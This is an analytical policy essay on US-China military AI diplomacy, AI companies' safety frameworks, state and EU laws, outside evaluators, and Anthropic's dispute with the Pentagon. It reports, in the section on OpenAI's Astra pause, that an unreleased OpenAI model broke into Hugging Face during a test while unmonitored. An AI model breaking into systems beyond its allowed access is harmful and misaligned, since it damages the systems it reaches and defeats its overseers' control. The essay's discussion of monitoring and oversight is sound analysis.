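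In September 2026, however, China let the Geneva group adopt elements that describe autonomous weapons much more broadly than China does. The description doesn't require a weapon to be indiscriminate, unstoppable or capable of learning. China gave up little, because the elements have no legal force, but its concession weakens the view that it will discuss only weapons that meet all five of its conditions.

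Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, includes China among the countries that "expressed support or willingness for a new protocol" at the Review Conference in November. That phrase could mean anything from demanding a protocol to not objecting to one. The summary also applies it to European and NATO states as a group, yet lists Britain, France, Germany and Turkey among the countries that resisted a new law. China seems not to have opposed a binding protocol, but it is unclear how firm its support was or what it thought the protocol should ban.

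Support was also safe for China, because Russia led the objections and could block a protocol alone. Suppose the military options China would lose under a strong protocol mattered ten times as much to it as the praise for supporting one. China would then gain by speaking in favour whenever the chance of adoption was below 10 per cent, even if it hoped the protocol would fail. With Russia opposed, the chance was probably well below that. The United States could also have stayed quiet and relied on Russia to block the protocol, but it published a paper recommending a non-binding text. Its reluctance is therefore easier to believe than China's willingness, because a government gains little praise by admitting that it doesn't want a treaty.

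### Chinese and American principles compared

Besides proposing a ban, China has published its own voluntary principles. It submitted a position paper on military AI to the CCW's Review Conference in December 2021 and issued another on the ethics of AI in 2022. In its 2025 working paper, China cited both and listed its general commitments, including complying with humanitarian law and minimising collateral casualties.

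The 2022 working paper calls for human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life, comprehensive training for the people who develop and use it, and more "self-restraint" in research. It also suggests that governments consider drawing up ethical norms as a priority. Each country would choose its own measures and how to carry them out.

As written, China's standard for human control is stricter than the Pentagon's. It requires that people be able to suspend a weapon "at any time", which takes a working communications link. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 lets some weapons finish an attack without one if they stay within the time and area the commander intended. But the directive names the officials who must approve a weapon and lists what they must check. China's paper has no such procedure, so it would be hard to show that anyone had failed to follow it.

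The five signs of sincerity give neither government a good score.

| Sign | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the promise is expensive | Congress, auditors and allies can object, but there is no set penalty | Mainly foreign criticism |
| The promise is precise | Detailed procedure, vague standard of human judgement | Detailed definition of a ban, vague rules for all other weapons |
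| Outsiders can inspect | No foreign inspection | No foreign inspection |
| The government keeps it when doing so hurts | No weapon publicly given up because of the principles | The same |
| Leaders bind their successors | Not yet, though a Senate bill would turn parts of the directive into law | No provision for it in the 2022 or 2025 paper |

The United States gives up somewhat more than China does by making its commitments, and it may soon do better at binding future administrations. This advantage comes more from its institutions than from its principles, and it has shrunk since the Pentagon created its Barrier Removal Board. China's leadership changes less often, so a promise by Xi Jinping might outlast one by an American president, but nothing in the papers would prevent Xi from reversing it.

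Foreign criticism may matter more to Beijing than the table implies, since Takei found that Americans' trust fell more when China broke a commitment than when Japan did. But China may expect Americans to distrust it whatever it does, and so believe it has little trust to lose.

### How each side reads the other

Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, thought in 2018 that China might be keeping its legal position ambiguous so it could develop autonomous weapons while appearing to side with states that wanted a ban. The Chinese military's concept of legal warfare includes seizing "legal principle superiority" and using law to restrict an opponent. A campaign for a ban could put more pressure on democracies, whose publics have more influence over their armed forces.

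In China's favor, Kania's assessment cited research by Iain Johnston showing that China after Mao had sometimes accepted arms control treaties that restricted its own forces. Kania also doubted that the Chinese armed forces would use fully autonomous weapons on a battlefield, because they value central control and hesitate to give even human subordinates much freedom. If this is right, China has its own reasons to keep humans in charge, much as the Pentagon has its own reasons to test weapons, so a rival can expect some restraint that does not depend on China's principles.

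China's later conduct fits either reading. Creutz notes that China displayed a robot dog with a machine gun in 2024 and first flew the Jiutian, a large drone that carries a swarm of smaller ones, in December 2025. Neither shows that China broke a promise, because it never promised not to build such weapons and outsiders can't tell how much control humans have over them.

There is much less published evidence on how Chinese analysts read the American principles. The AlphaGo research that Patell and Guest cite is about a company's program and doesn't show how Chinese officials interpret the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

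An analyst in Beijing could easily apply Kania's method to the United States. The State Department launched its declaration on responsible military AI within a month of the Pentagon's 2023 revision of its directive. The analyst might conclude that Washington wanted credit for restraint while it built the weapons, the same conclusion Kania reached about China when it proposed a ban and announced a swarm competition on the same day. Another possible explanation in both cases is that diplomats and weapons developers in large governments don't necessarily coordinate their announcements.

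### The nuclear statement of November 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American Political Declaration had contained a similar clause until its revision in November 2023, and now China, a rival, had accepted the idea. The two countries were not negotiating any binding proposal on AI and nuclear weapons, so the statement didn't displace one.

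It was cheap talk in the game-theory sense. There was no penalty for breaking it and no way to detect a breach, since neither country lets the other examine the software in its nuclear command system. Biden also had only about nine weeks left in office. But cheap talk can still be useful when two governments want to avoid the same accident. The table below uses invented numbers to show how much a government values each outcome.

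| | Rival keeps humans in control | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps humans in control | 10 | 2 |
| Government automates | 8 | 4 |

Let *p* be the probability a government assigns to its rival keeping humans in control. The government's expected payoff is 8*p* + 2 if it also keeps humans in control and 4*p* + 4 if it automates, so it should keep humans in control when *p* is at least one half. If both governments put *p* at 0.4, both automate, although each would prefer that neither did. A joint statement that raised *p* to 0.6 would change both decisions, even with no penalty for breaking it.

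A government that planned to automate would also want its rival to keep humans in control, because it would then get 8 instead of 4. It would therefore make the same statement, so the rival has limited reason to raise *p*. If automating while the rival held back were worth 12 rather than 8, automation would be the better choice for every value of *p*, and the statement would achieve nothing.

Neither government gains from a launch caused by a software error, so the original numbers are probably more accurate for nuclear weapons. On the battlefield, faster weapons may bring a real advantage. This would help explain why the leaders could agree on nuclear weapons but not on drones. A government that feared a surprise attack on its leaders might disagree even about nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system for launching a nuclear attack, which Creutz cites as an example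 of autonomy based on preset steps.

The statement also covers only the decision to launch. AI could still interpret radar data, warn of an attack and recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to decide would formally be in control but might have little basis for rejecting the AI's recommendation. Still, the statement gave officials in both countries agreed wording to cite against automating a launch, and it could be a starting point for discussing warning systems.

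### Talks up to December 2026

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials supported the idea partly because it would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may help win support in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to disclose less.

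The two governments held the first of these talks in September, under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited the White House. He urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on the technology, according to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

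If an American drone malfunctioned and fired on a Chinese ship, a quick explanation through this channel could prevent retaliation. The channel would work less well if one side had a reason to lie, because a government could call a deliberate attack a software fault.

Both governments published the September commitments in nearly the same words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. However, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while the Chinese text still called the technology AI. The difference is trivial, but it is a reason for caution about any agreement known mainly from one side's account.

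Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what they had agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes two versions. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

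The second version is much weaker. A general who ordered an offensive would satisfy it, even if thousands of drones then chose their own targets. Even the first version doesn't specify how much a human must do. Bot Mutiny repeats media reports that the American armed forces aim to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If 100 officers shared the work, each would have six minutes per decision, which might be enough for a real check, but if ten officers shared it, each would have 36 seconds.

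On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a written declaration. It reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but included no timetable or arms control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) does not list AI among the declaration's subjects. By 28 November, neither Washington nor Beijing had explained how the understanding on human involvement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

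The Shenzhen meeting took place during the Geneva conference. American delegates in Geneva said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons, but remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. They may have hoped the leaders' talks would make a treaty seem less necessary, but the available account doesn't say they cited the talks as a reason for refusing one. The United States had also opposed a treaty for years before the talks.

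Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint text defining a "major" operation and the human's role in it would make the promise easier to check and show whether the two governments mean the same thing by human involvement.

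## AI companies' safety frameworks and the laws that followed

Legislatures can bind AI companies without their consent, while treaties bind only the states that join them. Since no company has a veto like Russia's in Geneva, companies' principles are a fairer test of whether voluntary rules can lead to binding ones. By the end of 2025, California and New York had written parts of these principles into law, and the European Union had put some of them into a voluntary code backed by its AI Act.

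| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make eight commitments to the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first safety framework |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise frameworks at the Seoul summit |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes a strict safety bill, SB 1047 |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| September 2025 | California enacts a milder law, SB 53 |
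| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| February 2026 | Anthropic makes its strictest promises depend on its rivals |
| August 2026 | OpenAI slows training after its Astra model nears a danger threshold |

### The White House and Seoul commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first seven companies to make commitments to the White House. Eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to search their own models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights from theft and report what their models could and couldn't do. They stated that they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021, but Congress was not close to passing a comparable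 bill.

In Seoul, each company made a stricter promise: to publish a framework setting out which risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The frameworks were due by a summit in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed only twelve published frameworks that December. At least eight companies had therefore missed the deadline by ten months, with no penalty.

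### Did companies keep their word to the White House?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The whole team settled any disagreements.

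| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

Companies scored 53 per cent on average. They did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and none scored above two-thirds. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores they describe.

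A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company could have kept a promise and still scored zero. This matters most for security, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

The two researchers initially agreed on only 76 per cent of their 480 judgements, largely because the commitments were so vague. If people who had studied the text disagreed this often, an outside critic would struggle to prove a breach. The White House also set up no system to monitor the commitments.

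The scores also don't show that the commitments changed anything. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing practices better.

### What the three main frameworks promise

A typical rule in a safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

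| Framework | Main promises | How rivals affect it | Who controls changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Keep or improve its present safeguards against weapons misuse, and publish a report on risks every three to six months | Commits to delaying its most capable models only if it is clearly ahead, or if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards | The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors |
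| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Have sufficient safeguards before deploying a model with "High" capability, and halt development at "Critical" until it has specified safeguards | May relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system with weaker ones | Company leaders decide, and the board can reverse them |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Reduce risk to an acceptable level before the public release of a model that crosses a threshold | Counts rivals' weaker safeguards when it judges the risk its own model adds | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review them |

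No outsider can veto a change to any of the three frameworks. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as one in April 2026 that gave the trust the power to demand an external review of a risk report. Others made it looser. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers those safeguards had to stop.

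A company can also come back into compliance by changing the rule it broke. After the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and the next version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic argued that the longer interval would allow better tests. But a company could relax a rule in the same way after a serious breach.

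OpenAI's 2025 revision drew more criticism. The company had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported, but the new version allows the release of "High" capability models with sufficient safeguards. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds. The revision also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers and left it to OpenAI's other policies. Google's latest version, by contrast, added a lower tier of thresholds, so some precautions now start earlier.

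### Promises that depend on rivals

The largest retreat was Anthropic's, in February 2026. In earlier versions of its framework, the company had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. It now promises only what it expects to achieve alone and presents the stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

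Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons. Some of the safeguards it had planned for future models, particularly protection against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible without government help. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the thresholds turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not confidently claim that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous.

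Conditional promises can allow one company's weak safeguards to weaken those of its rivals. Suppose three companies' safeguards rate 8, 7 and 3 out of 10, and the two more careful companies have a clause like OpenAI's, which requires them only to stay more protective than the rival. Either could drop to 4 without breaking its framework. OpenAI would also have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but that judgement is easier to make once a rival's dangerous model is already available. If a law held the third company to 7, the other two could no longer cite its weak safeguards as a reason to lower their own.

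Anthropic's conditions are meant to work in the opposite direction, so that the company does more when its rivals do. But one applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can contain catastrophic risk. If there were five such competitors, and each independently had a 70 per cent chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all five would do so would be about 17 per cent. The other condition applies only while Anthropic has a clear lead. The policy allows the company to pause at other times but doesn't require it to.

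*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research institute GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The first point is persuasive, because a promise to pause that a company would break under pressure misleads regulators who rely on it. But the weakening did not begin with Anthropic, since OpenAI had adopted its clause on rivals ten months earlier.

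### OpenAI's pause over Astra

OpenAI has already had to apply its strictest rule. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have Critical cyber capability. This is roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

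OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and introduced monitoring that uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers. Delay hurts a company in close competition, so these pauses are better evidence of sincerity than anything in the framework's text.

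It is less clear whether the framework caused the pause. The break-in gave OpenAI good reason to improve its security anyway, and some Astra training continued under the new controls. OpenAI also decides which safeguards are adequate, so a "halt" lasts only as long as the company thinks it should. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for the model's release.

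In 2025, OpenAI said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. But it did not announce a revision until 18 August, eleven days after it decided that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI had not promised an earlier update, but the delay shows that capabilities can advance faster than such a document is revised.

The break-in exposed a more basic weakness. If dangerous capabilities trigger the safeguards, a company that underestimates a model may apply them too late without meaning to break any rule. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model responsible because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.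 The lawsuit could make inadequate safeguards far more expensive than in 2023, when companies risked a loss of reputation.

### One promise before and after it became law

Anthropic claims that the principles behind the voluntary frameworks helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because all three call for developers of the most capable models to publish a document on how they manage catastrophic risks, and companies had been writing such documents since 2023.

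| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Companies that chose to sign | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| Following it | Promised | Required by law |
| Changing it | At the company's discretion | The company must publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days |
| Stopping | No development or deployment if risks stay above the company's threshold | No general duty to stop |
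| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation, if the attorney general sues |

The law made the promise more binding and extended it to companies that had never signed, but it left out the commitment to stop. A company must describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and then follow that description, so a vague description creates a vague legal duty. The maximum fine for one violation is no more than 0.2 per cent of any covered company's annual revenue.

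The largest developers have also separated their legal documents from their voluntary ones. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. Its older framework remains in place and includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. The separation can be innocent, since each law defines catastrophic risk differently. But a company could put modest promises in the legally enforceable document and keep ambitious ones, such as OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical, in a document it can change freely. SB 53 limits this somewhat by prohibiting materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

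New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53. From January 2027, it will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the bill closer to SB 53.

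EU rules retain more of what companies promised in Seoul. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. Companies still judge first whether a risk is acceptable, but a European regulator can question their judgement.

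The frameworks seem to have led to laws that require companies to disclose their safety plans. Only Europe retained something like the promise to stop, in a voluntary code backed by a binding law.

### Lobbying and the federal bills

California's failed bill, SB 1047, would have gone well beyond the frameworks by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued in August 2024 that the federal government should regulate the most advanced AI. Anthropic obtained amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it mainly because it singled out large models without considering how people used them. These events don't show that the voluntary frameworks defeated the bill.

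OpenAI's later proposals are stronger evidence that companies use voluntary arrangements to avoid laws. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested to the White House that companies get relief from state AI laws in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. That August it wrote to Newsom that California should treat a company as meeting the state's requirements if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI didn't succeed, since Newsom signed SB 53 the following month.

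Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. A company that already publishes a safety framework gives up little when a law requires one, and it gains some protection from rivals that would rather not publish theirs. The supermarket in Dana and Nadler's study that already sells cage-free eggs is in a similar position.

California rejected the bill that went far beyond leading companies' practices and adopted the one that mostly matched them. If the frameworks influenced this choice, they made a disclosure law more likely and a stricter law less likely. But Newsom's concern for the state's technology industry could also explain the outcome, so the evidence that the frameworks made a stricter law less likely is weak.

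Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, more than three years after the companies promised to follow the White House commitments until regulation arrived. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the news site Transformer compared three federal proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

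| Proposal | Sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

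Each proposal in Congress goes further than any company's framework, because the company would no longer be the only one deciding whether to block a model. If the frameworks had satisfied the demand for regulation, members of Congress would have had little reason to propose this. The break-ins of 2026 probably increased that demand more than the frameworks reduced it. Anthropic blamed the long delay in regulation before then on a political climate that favoured competitiveness and economic growth over safety, which is a simpler explanation than the frameworks.

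Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that voluntary programmes reduce demand for a law mainly when the whole industry joins. Only twelve of twenty AI companies' frameworks have been published, and several of those are conditional on what rivals do, so legislators have an obvious reason to act.

### Have frameworks influenced any agreement between states?

There is no clear sign that AI companies' safety frameworks have taken the place of binding international agreements. The Seoul commitments came closest, because the British and South Korean governments secured them at an international summit and the signatories included a Chinese company, Zhipu AI. But the commitments were made by companies, and the governments' own declarations at the summit were also non-binding. The Council of Europe's AI convention, a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, lets each party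 decide whether to apply its obligations directly to private companies.

The EU is a partial exception. Its code is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with the AI Act, which is binding in all 27 member countries. However, the Act is EU legislation, which governments could pass by majority vote, and they had agreed to be bound by such votes long before anyone wrote a safety framework.

Frameworks could still supply wording for a treaty, since negotiators would need to specify which capabilities require which safeguards. Google writes that its recommended security levels will be effective only if the entire field applies them, and Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules. Both are in effect describing what an international agreement should do. But Anthropic's experience with thresholds is discouraging, because if a company with full access to its own model can't tell whether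 the model has crossed one, a foreign inspector with less access would find it even harder.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Outside inspection is more convincing than most company promises, provided the inspectors can see enough and publish what they find.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Even a few weeks' delay could matter, because a warning is much less useful after a model's release.

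Anthropic has given METR more access than its written policy requires. The policy requires a full external review only when a risk report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version omits information outsiders would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model meets the first condition, and its officers, board or trust decide on the second. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. METR's wider access is therefore mostly voluntary, and Anthropic could presumably withdraw it.

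Inspectors might also make conditional promises more useful. Anthropic's policy depends on strong evidence about its competitors, and METR now has staff or agreements at two of the leading companies. Confidentiality will prevent METR from telling either company everything it learns about the other, but a public statement from METR that both had adequate safeguards would be much better evidence than either company's own report.

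A dispute at OpenAI matters because inspectors rely on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it.

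Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may legitimately fire people who mishandle secrets, even if they do so while talking to a safety evaluator. But the three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If staff become more careful about what they say to METR, METR will learn less, whatever the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI announced its agreements with the four outside groups about five weeks later. The agreements may have been a response to the criticism, or they may already have been in preparation.

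SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report it to a private evaluator such as METR. The government evaluators in the draft SAFE AI Act would presumably count as authorities, and a company could not end their access if that access became inconvenient.

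## Company limits on military use

Safety frameworks mostly cover a model's capabilities, but AI companies have also promised to limit how customers use their models. Some once ruled out weapons or all military work. These promises are hard to keep when a company's own government is a customer, objects to the limits, and has large contracts to award.

### Google and OpenAI

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google did not renew its contract, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), and published a set of AI principles. It promised not to pursue weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others injure them, according to Data Center Dynamics. It also ruled out surveillance that violated international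 norms.

Google removed both promises on 4 February 2025. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) quotes the replacement, which offers "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep Google's work in line with users' goals, international law and human rights. Fortune (2025) reported that two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited a "global competition" for leadership in AI.

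Google's old rule left room to argue about a product's "principal purpose", but a contract to build a missile's guidance system would clearly have broken it. It is hard to think of a contract that would clearly break the new rule, under which Google decides what oversight is "appropriate", much as the Pentagon decides what level of human judgement is appropriate.

In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but still barred customers from using its service to develop or use weapons. OpenAI said that it wanted simpler rules and that some national security work suited its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

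Both companies drew criticism, but neither is known to have lost significant business over the change. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. By September 2026 The Intercept had sued for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the companies' relationship with the military as close.

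Google may well have meant its pledge in 2018, since it had just given up a contract and went on to keep the pledge for more than six years. But military work became more attractive while the penalty for changing the principles stayed close to zero, so an outsider could not have relied on the pledge to last.

### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a much better test, because the company kept two limits after the government had threatened to punish it.

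| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | US defence and intelligence agencies start using Claude, Anthropic's AI model |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million |
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon asks Anthropic to remove all its limits on use |
| 9 January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth requires "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
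| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using its products |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |
| 26 March | A judge in San Francisco suspends one designation and the wider bans |
| 27 August | The same judge rules them unlawful |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation |
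| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Most of this account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic already allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and during the negotiations it agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions. It kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

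Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of any person's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on practical grounds. He wrote that they might prove critical to national defence but that today's models were too unreliable to run them, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability.

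Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. The Pentagon also argued that existing law and military policy made Anthropic's limits unnecessary, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

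Defense Department Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its review, and the department can rewrite the directive. A contract that banned lethal autonomous warfare would therefore have been stricter than current policy. Late in the talks, the Pentagon offered compromise wording, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the accompanying legal language would let the department disregard the safeguards "at will".

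Even if the Pentagon had accepted the limits, Anthropic could not have checked whether it obeyed them. The court found that the limits were purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

### The government's measures

In the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with two measures that are difficult to reconcile: designating it a supply chain risk, and using the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions on the ground that Claude was essential to national security.

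Three days later Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. The formal designations in March were narrower and excluded the company from certain military systems and contracts.

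Anthropic told the California court that, by its own forecast, the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract. The March injunction prevented some of the harm. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had since increased.

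Officials did not consistently treat the company as a threat. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract wording that the two sides were "very close". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

### Who should decide on lawful uses?

The government's strongest argument is that voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but have no say over who runs an AI company. Many people may like Anthropic's two limits, but another supplier could use the same power to stop the armed forces from defending an ally. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer adds that a company remains free to criticise the government and decline its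 business.

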